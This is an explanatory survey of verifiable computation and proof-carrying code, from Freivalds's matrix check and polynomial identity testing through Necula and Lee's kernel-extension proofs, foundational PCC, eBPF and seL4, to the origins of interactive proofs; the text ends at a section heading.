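# Proof-carrying code and verifiable computation for checking untrusted workers

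## The problem of checking a worker you do not trust

Verifiable computation is the study of how one party, the client, can check a computation done by another, the worker, without repeating it. The worker returns a result with a proof, and the client checks the proof before relying on the result. (Much of the literature calls the client the verifier and the worker the prover.) In proof-carrying code, a related line of research that dates from 1996, the supplier of a program attaches a logical proof that the program follows a stated rule. The same mathematics applies whether the worker is a rented server, a stranger's computer or an AI agent, because it does not depend on the worker being honest or competent.

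Suppose a phone uses a server to multiply two large tables of numbers. The table the server returns may be wrong because of an accident such as a hardware fault or lost data, because an intruder controls the machine, or because the operator skipped the work and sent plausible numbers. *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish, 2011) gives a real example from volunteer computing. About 30 scientific projects ran on the spare cycles of strangers' computers through a platform called BOINC, and some volunteers returned wrong answers.

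The phone needs to check that the table is right without doing much work. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) requires that checking a result take substantially less effort than computing it from scratch. Without that condition the problem is trivial, since the phone could do the multiplication itself and would have no reason to use a worker. Many schemes have a long preparation step that the client performs once, so they save work overall only when the client reuses that preparation for many inputs. *Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification* (Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues, 2016) describes efficiency in this amortized sense.

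Engineers had several answers before any of this theory was practical:

- **Redo the work.** The client then needs the storage and computing power whose absence made it hire a worker. Buchmann and colleagues note that this rules out weak devices such as smartphones, as well as very large jobs.
- **Hire several workers and take the majority answer.** This multiplies the bill, and it helps only if the workers fail independently. Three servers with the same faulty library, or the same owner, can agree on the same wrong table.
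- **Recheck a random sample of the work.** A sample finds errors that are frequent and will probably miss a single wrong entry among a million.
- **Trust a signature.** A digital signature shows who sent the table and that nobody altered it on the way. The holder of the key can sign a wrong table as easily as a right one, so the client is back to trusting the worker's reputation.

Secure hardware uses a chip that certifies what software is running on it, so the user must trust the chip's maker instead of the server's operator. In an early version of their survey of the field, Walfish and Blumberg observed that each such remedy assumes something about the kind of computation or the way the computer fails. The proofs this field studies make neither assumption. The published version, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (2015), opens with an idea from a 1991 paper by Babai, Fortnow,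 Levin and Szegedy, who imagined one reliable PC overseeing "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware.

### Two different claims

In this field, "proof" can mean a proof that a program obeys a particular rule on every input, or a proof that a particular output is what program F gives on input x. Much confusion comes from conflating the two.

Suppose the phone's owner downloads a route planner. A proof of the first kind might establish that the planner never reads the address book, whatever start and destination the owner types in. The phone checks this proof once, before the planner first runs, and the proof covers every later run. Now suppose the planner needs more computing power than the phone has, so a server runs it. A proof of the second kind establishes that the route on the screen is the one the planner produces for tonight's map and destination, so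 tomorrow's route needs a new proof.

Neither claim implies the other. A server can correctly run a badly written planner, and the proof of correct execution will then show only that the bad route is the planner's output. Proving that a planner works well does not help if the server ran a different program. The two claims are useful together. If F provably returns a shortest route on every map, and y is provably the output of F on this map, then y is a shortest route on this map. Proof-carrying code supplies the first kind of claim, and verifiable computation supplies the second.

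The client has to define a *specification*, a precise statement of what the proof must establish. For example, "the planner never reads these memory addresses" is a specification, but "the planner is safe" is too vague to be one. The proof covers only what the specification states, so it doesn't cover anything the client meant to include but left out.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the client to rely on an accepted proof. It includes the specification, the program that checks the proof, the device that runs this program, and any mathematical assumptions the method needs. The worker, which the client cannot inspect, is outside the trusted base. The client still has to trust the base, but the base is smaller than the worker, and the client can inspect it, at least in principle. How much smaller it is depends on the system.

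Three more terms describe the proof method itself. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a standard textbook, starts from the first two.

*Completeness* means that the client always accepts an honest worker's proof of a true statement. *Soundness* means that, whatever the worker does, the client accepts a false statement with at most negligible probability. The two conflict only in trivial cases, such as a client that rejects every proof, which is perfectly sound but useless. Conventional definitions allow an error probability as high as one third, because repeating the check reduces it quickly. If an honest worker always passes, a client can run the check 81 times with fresh random choices and reject unless every run succeeds. The probability of accepting a false statement is then at most $(1/3)^{81}$, which is below $2^{-128}$, Thaler's example of the small error that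 cryptographic applications require.

A proof is *succinct* if it is much shorter than the computation it covers and much quicker to check. A log of every step the server took would be complete and sound, since the phone could check it line by line, but it would not be succinct.

### Freivalds's check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds published a check for matrix products that has soundness, completeness and low cost, and fits in a few lines. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, one multiplies the entries of row i of A with those of column j of B, pair by pair, and adds up. Let the phone's two matrices, and the product that the server claims, be

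$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The phone picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies it by B, then multiplies the result by A:

$$Br=(5+12,\;7+16)=(17,23),\qquad A(Br)=(17+46,\;51+92)=(63,143).$$

Separately it multiplies the claimed product by the same vector:

$$Cr=(19+44,\;43+100)=(63,143).$$

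The two agree, so the phone accepts C without computing AB. If C = AB, they must agree for every r, because A(Br) = (AB)r, so the check is complete. If the server changes the 50 to 51, the second entry of Cr becomes 43 + 102 = 145 instead of 143, and the phone rejects C, again without computing AB.

The check saves work through the order of its operations. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The check needs only three matrix-vector products, which take n² multiplications each. For n = 1,000, the check takes 3 million multiplications and the textbook method takes a billion.

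Freivalds's check can accept a wrong product. With r = (1, 0), the phone would have checked only the first column of C and missed the false 51. A server that could predict r = (1, 2) could replace the second row, (43, 50), with (45, 49), and the forgery would pass because 45 + 2 × 49 and 43 + 2 × 50 both equal 143. So the vector must be random, and the phone must keep it secret until the server has returned C.

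How random is enough? Freivalds drew every entry of the vector at random. Thaler uses a variant that needs one random number s, drawn from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p larger than n², and takes the vector (1, s, s², …, sⁿ⁻¹), with all arithmetic modulo p, that is, keeping only remainders after division by p. A wrong C then passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. In the small example with p = 101, the false 51 escapes only if s = 0 and the forged row only if s = 2, so each has one chance in 101. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and the prime $2^{61}-1$, the bound is about one in 2 quadrillion. (One wrinkle: the check establishes equality modulo p. For whole-number matrices the phone should choose p larger than any entry of the true product and refuse entries outside the range.)

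Mathematicians have known since Strassen's work in 1969 how to multiply matrices in fewer than n³ steps, and many expected the number of steps to fall eventually to almost n², which would leave the check with little advantage for very large matrices. In a November 2026 preprint, OpenAI argued that this cannot happen because the best achievable exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the proof for methods that use no division. If the proof holds, checking a large enough product takes fewer steps than any possible way of computing it, though perhaps only by a factor that grows like the fourth root of n. Whatever the limit is, the gap is much wider in practice because nobody can use the methods with the lowest exponents. *Matrix Multiplication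 from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that gets as close to the exponent 9/4 as one likes, but describes it as "galactic", meaning that its hidden constant factors are enormous.

Freivalds's check also requires no extra computation from the worker, because the answer C is the whole proof. The check is valid however the worker arrived at C, even by guessing. Most computations have no such shortcut. For an arbitrary program, the worker has to produce additional evidence, and for a long time this took far too much computation to be practical. Thaler estimates that naive implementations of the early theory would take trillions of years to produce a proof, even for very short computations.

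### Finite fields and polynomials

The check works for a reason that nearly every later cryptographic proof system also relies on. The entries in the second row of C can be read as the coefficients of the polynomial 43 + 50s, and those in the forged row give 45 + 49s. Multiplying a row by (1, s) evaluates its polynomial at s, so the phone is checking whether two polynomials agree at a random point. Two different straight lines cross at most once. More generally, two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots.

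This fact holds in any *field*, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The fractions form a field. So do the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p, and since there are only p of them, this is a *finite field*. Modulo 17, 2 · 3² + 4 = 22 becomes 5. Division also works. Modulo 5, the product of 3 and 2 is 6, which becomes 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 2, and 4/3 is 4 · 2 = 8, which becomes 3. The modulus has to be prime. Modulo 8, the polynomial x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7), so the argument would fail. Finite fields are also practical because numbers stay within a fixed size and there are no rounding errors that could be mistaken for real differences.

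Real computations call for polynomials in many variables, and for these the tool is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which several mathematicians found independently in the late 1970s. The *total degree* of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any one of its terms, so 7x²y + 6y⁴ has total degree 4. Let F be a finite field with |F| elements. If g is a polynomial over F that is not identically zero and has total degree at most d, and one picks every coordinate of a point at random from F, then

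$$\Pr[g(\text{point})=0]\;\le\;\frac{d}{|F|}.$$

Applying the lemma to the difference of two polynomials shows that two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, which is the form that proof systems use. With two variables, degree 4 and a field of 101 elements, that is at most 404 of the 10,201 points. The bound depends only on the degree and the size of the field, not on the number of variables, and the designer of a protocol can make the field as large as needed.

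Encoding two tables as low-degree polynomials amplifies any difference between them. If the tables differ in a single entry, a client who samples entries at random will probably miss it. But their polynomials differ at almost every point, so one random sample is very likely to expose the difference. Later protocols encode a program's entire execution this way, so a single incorrect step makes an equation between polynomials fail at nearly every point.

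### Hash functions and commitments

The same trick can be used to compare files. If two people hold files of a million characters, one of them can treat the characters as coefficients, evaluate the polynomial at a random s modulo a prime just above a trillion, and send s and the result. The other does the same calculation on their own file and compares results. This takes 80 bits instead of 7 million, and misses a difference less than once in a million tries. Such a fingerprint is a simple *hash function*, a rule that turns long data into a short value. It protects only against someone who does not know s beforehand. Someone who knew that s = 2, for example, could replace the row (43, 50) with (45, 49), because both give 143.

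A *cryptographic* hash function, such as the standard SHA-3, must be secure even against an adversary who knows the function completely. Inputs with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding two of them should be computationally infeasible. It should also be infeasible to recover an unknown random input from its hash. These properties let a worker make a *commitment* by publishing a short value that fixes some data, such as a table or the weights of an AI model, and revealing the data later or never. To hide data that others could guess, the worker mixes in a long random string before hashing. After publishing the value, the worker cannot switch to different data without finding two inputs with the same hash. Freivalds's check requires the client to choose its random challenge after the data is fixed, and a commitment makes this possible without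 the client having to receive all the data first. However, it adds to the trusted base the assumption that the worker cannot break the hash, which Freivalds's bound does not need because it holds even against a server with unlimited computing power.

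## Proof-carrying code, 1996 to the 2010s

The kernel of an operating system controls the machine's memory and devices, so a fault in kernel code can corrupt everything else on the machine. Applications still put small pieces of their own code there for speed, and in the mid-1990s kernels mostly dealt with the risk by supervising that code while it ran. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) of Carnegie Mellon University proposed establishing that the code was safe before running it. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the application supplies a proof that its code is safe. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the machine code at full speed, with no further checks. The kernel is the client, and the worker is whoever supplies the program, known in the literature as the *producer*.

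### The safety policy

The client begins by publishing a *safety policy*, which is the specification in this scheme. It has three parts:

- The *precondition* describes the state of the machine at the moment when the client starts the foreign program.
- The *verification-condition generator* is a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program is safe.
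- The *axioms* are the rules of inference that a proof of this formula may use.

A policy can also contain a postcondition, which must hold when the program ends.

Necula and Lee's worked example is a kernel that keeps a table with one entry for each process. An entry consists of two neighbouring 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code that works on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may touch no other memory. When the kernel calls the code, it puts the address of the tag in r0, one of the processor's registers (its few built-in storage slots). The precondition is then

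$$r_0 \bmod 2^{64}=r_0\;\wedge\;\text{readable}(r_0)\;\wedge\;\text{readable}(r_0+8)\;\wedge\;\bigl(M[r_0]\neq 0\Rightarrow \text{writable}(r_0+8)\bigr)$$

where M[a] is the content of memory at address a, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The first clause states that r0 holds an ordinary 64-bit value. The other clauses are permissions. No axiom makes any other address readable or writable, so the producer cannot prove that code touching other memory is safe.

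Necula and Lee define "safe" using an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. The imaginary processor checks that the address is readable before every load from memory and writable before every store. If a check fails, the processor has no next step and is stuck. A program is safe if it never causes the processor to get stuck. The designer of the policy can prove the generator correct against this definition without building or running the imaginary processor.

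### From seven instructions to a formula

For each instruction, the generator computes a *verification condition*, a formula that must be true just before the instruction for the rest of the program to run safely. The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, with one rule for each kind of instruction. In the rules below, VC(i) is the condition before instruction i, and s and d are registers.

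| Instruction i | What it does | VC(i) |
|---|---|---|
| ADD s, n, d | sets d to s + n | VC(i+1), with s + n in place of d |
| LOAD d, n(s) | sets d to M[s + n] | readable(s + n), and VC(i+1) with M[s + n] in place of d |
| STORE s, n(d) | sets M[d + n] to s | writable(d + n), and VC(i+1) with the updated memory in place of M |
| BRANCH s, k | skips the next k instructions if s = 0 | if s = 0, then VC(i+k+1); if s ≠ 0, then VC(i+1) |
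| RETURN | ends the program | the postcondition |

The generator works mainly by substitution, which goes back to a method that Robert Floyd published in 1967. If r1 must be writable after an instruction that sets r1 to r0 + 8, then r0 + 8 must be writable before it. By rewriting one formula in this way, the generator covers all values without trying particular ones.

The example program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. With the Alpha's instruction names shortened, it reads:

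```
1  ADD     r0, 8, r1     r1 becomes the address of the data word
2  LOAD    r0, 8(r0)     r0 becomes the data
3  LOAD    r2, -8(r1)    r2 becomes the tag
4  ADD     r0, 1, r0     add 1 to the data
5  BRANCH  r2, 1         if the tag is 0, skip the next instruction
6  STORE   r0, 0(r1)     write the data back
7  RETURN
```

Necula and Lee made the code awkward on purpose. It loads and increments the data before it knows whether it will need them, it reuses r0 for something new, and it reaches the tag through r1. Fast machine code is full of such tricks, and the generator takes them in its stride:

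- Before 7, the condition is simply "true", because this kernel demands nothing of the final state.
- Before 6, it is writable(r1).
- Before 5, it is r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1).
- Before 4, it is the same, because r0 does not occur in it.
- Before 3, it is readable(r1 − 8) ∧ (M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)).
- Before 2, the generator adds readable(r0 + 8).
- Before 1, it puts r0 + 8 in place of r1 throughout.

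The *safety predicate*, the formula that the producer has to prove, states that the precondition implies this last condition for every value of r0 and every content of memory:

$$\forall r_0\,\forall M:\ \text{Pre}\Rightarrow \text{readable}(r_0+8)\wedge\text{readable}(r_0+8-8)\wedge\bigl(M[r_0+8-8]\neq0\Rightarrow\text{writable}(r_0+8)\bigr)$$

If the tag is at address 1000, for example, the precondition grants exactly the permissions the program needs, which are to read addresses 1000 and 1008 and to write address 1008 if the word at 1000 is not zero.

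The proof is short. The first part is a clause of the precondition, and the other two follow from the remaining clauses given that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. This equation needs an axiom because arithmetic in a 64-bit register wraps around, so 2⁶⁴ + 5 would become 5. The axiom covers only values below 2⁶⁴, which is why the precondition has its first clause.

### Checking the proof

When the package arrives, the client runs its own copy of the generator on the code to produce the formula. It cannot take the formula from the producer, who could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. The client then checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly this formula.

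Necula and Lee turned this check into type-checking, a routine job that most compilers do. They wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, a small language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin had designed for defining logics. An ordinary type-checker rejects a program that passes text to a function that needs a number. LF has much finer types. Every formula A has a type of its own, "proof of A", and every rule of inference is a function between such types. The rule that lets one infer B from "A implies B" and A becomes

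$$\text{imp\_e}:\ \text{proof}(A\Rightarrow B)\to\text{proof}(A)\to\text{proof}(B).$$

In the example, the producer applies this function to the last clause of the precondition and to the assumption that the tag is not zero, and gets an object of type proof(writable(r0 + 8)). A whole proof is a set of nested function calls like this one. If the type of the outermost call is "proof of the safety predicate", the proof is valid.

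Finding a proof can take ingenuity, and no algorithm succeeds for every true formula, but checking a proof is mechanical. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and it validated the example's proof in 1.4 milliseconds. The code and proof together were 340 bytes long.

A theorem connects the formula to the program's behaviour. Suppose the safety predicate has a proof, and the program starts in any state that satisfies the precondition. Then every state that it reaches on the imaginary processor is either a final state that satisfies the postcondition or a state from which it can take another step. So it never gets stuck, which means that none of the checks on loads and stores ever fails. A real Alpha differs from the imaginary one only in leaving out those checks, so it behaves identically, and the client loses nothing by running the code unsupervised. (This assumes that the imaginary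 processor describes the real one correctly. Necula and Lee left out timing, caches and interrupts because their policies did not depend on them.)

An attacker might alter the package in transit. If someone deletes instruction 5, the program writes the data word whatever the tag is, and the client's generator produces an unconditional writable(r0 + 8). The old proof does not fit this formula, and no new proof exists, because the precondition allows the tag to be zero and the data word to be unwritable. If someone instead changes the 1 in instruction 4 to a 2, the formula stays the same because no verification condition includes that number. The old proof still fits, and the client accepts the program. The program now adds 2 instead of 1, which its author did not intend, but the kernel's table is as safe as before, and the policy covers only that table. Changes to the proof are no more dangerous,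 because the client rejects the altered proof unless it is still a valid proof of the right formula.

### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small routine that selects which incoming network packets to pass to an application. It runs inside the kernel thousands of times a second, so its speed matters. Necula and Lee took their policy from the BSD Packet Filter, the standard system of the time. Under this policy, a filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may branch only forwards, which guarantees that the filter terminates. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and timed them on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon.

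| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Validation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

After validation, these filters ran faster than all three alternatives. The BSD system was about ten times slower because it interprets each filter and checks every access as it happens. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code itself. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters with such checks, even though the checks were loosened to let a filter read the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet. The third alternative was Modula-3, a safe programming language with a trusted compiler. Every Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long,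 which makes many bounds checks unnecessary. The safety policy included this fact in its precondition, but Modula-3's types could not express it.

Checking the proof takes a millisecond or two, while the alternatives start with almost no delay. For filter 4, proof-carrying code made up for this delay after 1,200 packets against the BSD interpreter, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against fault isolation. At the roughly 1,000 packets a second that Necula and Lee counted on their network, 28,000 packets take 28 seconds to arrive.

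The result is impressive, but the programs were tiny and had no loops, and the method's inventors wrote them. The theorem prover that found the proofs was, in Necula and Lee's words, "admittedly a toy". It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help. When it failed, the programmer had to add another fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

### Loops, and extensions to ML

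The backward pass works only if every branch goes forwards. In a loop, the condition before the first instruction and the condition after the last would depend on each other. The remedy, also Floyd's, is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The generator uses the invariant to split the loop into loop-free pieces and treats each as a small program.

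Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an internet packet's header. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But their system could not find the loop invariant the proof needed, so they wrote it by hand. They called finding such invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

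*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the usual citation for the method, considers a case in which invariants are easy. Programs in the language ML cannot confuse a number with a memory address, because the compiler checks every type. That guarantee is lost when a program is linked with a routine written in C or assembly language. Necula's policy restores the guarantee through rules that describe how an ML compiler called TIL lays out each type in memory. For instance, a non-empty list is the address of two readable words, where the first holds an element and the second holds the rest of the list.

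The foreign routine in the study adds up a list whose elements are either integers or pairs of integers. Its loop invariant is only that one register holds such a list and another holds an integer. The first part of the formula to prove is that the invariant is true when the loop begins. The second is that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, and that the invariant implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Proving both parts amounts to a proof by induction that covers lists of any length.

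Invariants of this kind are little more than lists of types, so simple rules were enough to find them, but they also guarantee little. The postcondition only requires the result to be an integer, so a routine that always returned 0 would pass.

### Compilers that write the proofs

A compiler for a safe language determines the type of every value in a program, but most compilers discard this information after checking the source. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that keeps it. Touchstone translates a safe subset of C into optimized Alpha code and records an invariant for each loop as it does so. A separate program then generates the verification conditions, proves them and checks the proofs.

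One example compiled by Touchstone sums an array. In a safe language, the program must check that i is within bounds before each access to element i. Touchstone removes this check because i starts at 0 and only grows, and the loop ends when i reaches the array's length. It records i ≥ 0 in the loop invariant. From this and the loop's exit test, the prover can show that every access is within bounds, so the client can still establish that the code is safe.

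On eight benchmark programs, Touchstone's code ran about 10% faster than the GNU C compiler's and about 12% slower than that of DEC's own compiler, although both of those compilers omitted bounds checks. Compiling took 72% of the total time, proving took 22%, and generating the conditions and checking the proofs took the remaining 6%. The client has to repeat or trust only these last two steps, because a mistake in the compiler or the prover leads to a proof that fails. Failed proofs exposed so many compiler bugs during development that Necula and Lee credited the method with cutting the work to three person-months. Only one bug they met escaped, because the code it produced was wrong but still type-safe.

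Special J extended the approach to Java, a widely used language. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes this compiler, which turns Java programs into machine code for Intel processors with proofs of type safety. It handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but not yet threads or loading new classes at run time. Certifying compilers removed the human from the process but made it less general, since they prove only the guarantees that the source language already gives, not properties specific to the client.

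The underlying scheme has no such limit. Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, works out a privacy rule for a program that may read local files and send data over the network, but may not send anything after it has read a file. The generator records the program's calls and adds to each "send" the condition that the record contains no "read". The rule is stricter than necessary, because it forbids sending even data unrelated to the file. Someone also has to write the rule and its axioms. In 2026 researchers returned to rules of this sort for single actions of AI agents.

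### Smaller proofs

Touchstone's proofs were on average 2.5 times as long as the code they covered, which matters for a phone or a smartcard. Much of that length was repetition. The LF proof of a trivial formula such as F ⇒ (F ∧ F) contains six copies of F, and the proof for a conjunction of n copies of F contains up to n²/2. *Implicit LF* leaves most of the copies blank, and the checker fills them in from the formula, which it has already computed for itself. Special J's proofs were between 10% and 40% of the size of the code.

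Necula and Rahul (2001) replaced the written-out proof with a string of hints from the producer, called an *oracle*. The client's checker searches for a proof, and wherever more than one rule might apply, it reads from the oracle which one to try. A choice among four rules takes two bits, and a step where only one rule fits takes none. For Java programs, the oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code, a thirtieth of the size of the older written-out proofs. If an oracle is wrong, the search reaches a dead end and the client rejects the program.

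### A smaller trusted base

These improvements in size made the checker more complicated, and the client has to trust the checker. Andrew Appel of Princeton University pointed out that the client also has to trust the verification-condition generator, which in Special J was a 23,000-line C program (Appel 2001, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*). If the generator has a bug, the client may check a flawless proof of the wrong formula. The typing rules are another risk, since Special J's policy for Java had about 150 of them. Its designers had proved such rules sound on paper, for a simplified version of the system.

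Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, moved both out of the trusted base. They start from ordinary mathematical logic and define each machine instruction in it, as a relation between the state of the machine before and after. An instruction that adds registers j and k into register i, for example, is the relation

$$r'(i)=r(j)+r(k)\;\wedge\;\forall x\neq i:\ r'(x)=r(x)\;\wedge\;m'=m,$$

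where r and m are the registers and memory before, and r′ and m′ the same after. The definition of a load includes the clause that the address is readable, so a forbidden load has no "after". In this *foundational* version, a program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. That is the definition of the imaginary processor again, but now it is part of the theorem, and the client no longer needs a generator. Types get definitions too. "Pair" means two neighbouring readable words with suitable contents, and the typing rules are lemmas, which the producer has to prove. The client need not know which language the program came from, and a producer can use a type system that the client has never heard of.

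How small does the trusted base become? Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built the smallest useful checker they could, for programs on Sun's Sparc processor, and counted lines:

| System | Trusted base (lines of code) |
|---|---|
| Other Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Special J | 36,000 |
| Foundational checker | under 2,700 |

They cite a finding that the first web browsers with Java averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J's trusted base would contain about twelve such bugs and the foundational one about one. The comparison is crude, since lines of code differ and proof checkers are written more carefully than 1990s browsers were, but the difference is large enough that the foundational base should still have fewer bugs.

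Of the 2,700 lines, 1,865 are specification, and more than half of those describe what the Sparc's instructions do. The proof checker is the smaller part. Shrinking it further would gain little because, as Appel and colleagues put it, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". The axioms need the same care, because LF would accept a one-line declaration that some object is a proof of every formula, and the checker would then accept any program.

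This makes more work for the producer, whose proofs must now derive typing rules from first principles instead of citing them. Finding suitable definitions took years of research. The first model could not handle records whose fields change after creation, which most programs need. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* page, the paper that combined the pieces dates from 2010, eleven years after Appel and Felty's first version.

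### Relatives in Prolog, Java and Linux

A certificate can be the result of a program analysis instead of a logical proof, if checking the result is easier than computing it. Albert, Puebla and Hermenegildo proposed this in *Abstraction-Carrying Code*, a mid-2000s study of Prolog programs. Their analyser runs a program on descriptions of values, such as "a list of numbers" or "a file name that begins with /tmp/", and repeats this until the descriptions stop changing. The producer sends the final table of descriptions, and the client checks in a single pass that the table is consistent with the program.

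The analysis runs automatically and can cover properties that ordinary types cannot express, such as whether a program ends or how much memory it uses. But over 20 test programs, checking was only about 1.6 times faster than the original analysis, and the certificates were on average 1.4 times as long as the source code. With such a small speedup, a client with a fast machine could reasonably run the analysis itself.

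The most widespread relative of proof-carrying code is in Java. Java programs are distributed as *bytecode*, instructions for a virtual machine, and the receiving machine checks their types before running them. The original checker needed repeated passes to work out which types each variable could hold where branches meet. For small devices, Sun introduced a virtual machine called KVM that requires the producer to list those types in tables in the file, so that one pass is enough. Standard Java adopted the same approach, and since version 7, released in 2011, new class files must include these tables. Necula counts such checkers as partial cases of proof-carrying code, since the untrusted file includes information solely to make checking easier. The description is fair, but the policy is fixed as type safety, so the tables cannot express the kernel's rule about tags.

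Linux, by contrast, checks user-supplied kernel code without requiring a proof from its producer. Its system for running such code, eBPF, grew out of the BSD Packet Filter that Necula and Lee had used for comparison, and since 2014 it has spread from packet filters to monitoring and security tools. The kernel's verifier follows the program's possible paths, tracks the type and range of values in each register, and rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is in bounds. The kernel then compiles the program to machine code, so it runs fast, as a proof-carrying filter would.

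eBPF programmers don't have to supply proofs, which surely helps explain why eBPF caught on. But the kernel now has to do the reasoning as well as the checking. The verifier has grown to more than 20,000 lines of C, all in the trusted base, and it rejects safe programs that it cannot prove safe, so programmers rewrite working code until it passes. Its bugs are also security holes. In 2020, a mistake in how it tracked the ranges of 32-bit values let an ordinary user read and write kernel memory. In Necula and Lee's design, the same mistake in the producer's prover would have led to a proof that the kernel rejects.

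### Why it did not come into general use

Proof-carrying code did what its inventors claimed, but almost nobody sends programs with proofs. For type safety, where compilers can write the proofs, clients could get most of the benefit with less work by other means, such as Java's tables. For anything beyond type safety, people had to find the invariants and often guide the prover by hand. Necula concedes that proofs generally require human involvement, and more of it as the policy grows more complex. The scheme moves this work from the client to the producer, who knows the program better, but does not reduce it.

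Proof-carrying code also required coordination, because a producer can write one proof for many clients only if they all use the same policy and axioms. Necula admitted in 1997 that he had chosen his rules of arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding to them as the need arose, and that wide use would require every checker to adopt the same logic. No such standard emerged. App stores and software companies settled on digital signatures, which need no logic but require the client to trust the signer.

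The clearest measure of the effort a proof takes comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel from the Australian research centre NICTA. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification, which is a much stronger property than memory safety. seL4 is not strictly proof-carrying code, because no client checks the proof before loading the kernel, although anyone can rerun it. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took about two person-years to write. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of code, and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that verifying a second kernel of the same kind would take 6 person-years.

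Until AI systems began to write such proofs in the mid-2020s, few organizations could justify the work of proving software correct if it changed every month, since each change to the code can break the proof. The work also cannot start until somebody has written down what the program should do. For seL4, this formal specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code.

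## Interactive proofs and the delegation of computation, 1985 to 2008

A packet filter's safety proof is a text that the client checks from beginning to end. The second line of research started from a looser idea of proof, in which the client asks the worker random questions and accepts a small risk of error. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined such an *interactive proof* in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, submitted in 1985. The two parties exchange messages about a statement that both know. The client may toss coins and must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The worker may have unlimited computing power. Except with negligible probability, the exchange must be complete, and it must be sound whatever the worker does, so the client needs to trust only its own coin tosses.

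An early example of an interactive proof concerns squares in modular arithmetic. Modulo 15, among the numbers that share no factor with 15, the only squares are 1 and 4. Suppose the worker claims that 2 is not a square. The client secretly picks a number z that shares no factor with 15 and tosses a coin. It sends z² on heads and 2z² on tails, and the worker has to say how the coin fell. Since z² is always 1 or 4 and 2z² is always 2 or 8, a worker who can recognize squares is always right. Now suppose the worker falsely claims that 4 is not a square. Then z² and 4z² are both equally likely to be 1 or 4, so the worker can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. For a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to recognize squares quickly without knowing the modulus's factors, so the client learns something it could not have worked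 out alone.

The same paper introduced *zero knowledge*, the property that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. The protocol above may lack this property, because a client that breaks the rules by sending the number 42 learns whether 42 is a square, which it may not have been able to find out otherwise.

László Babai had independently invented a version with public coins, in which the worker sees all the client's coin tosses. He named the client Arthur and the all-powerful worker Merlin. Public coins would break the protocol about squares, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that every statement with an interactive proof also has one with public coins. Removing the interaction later turned out to require public coins.

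### IP = PSPACE

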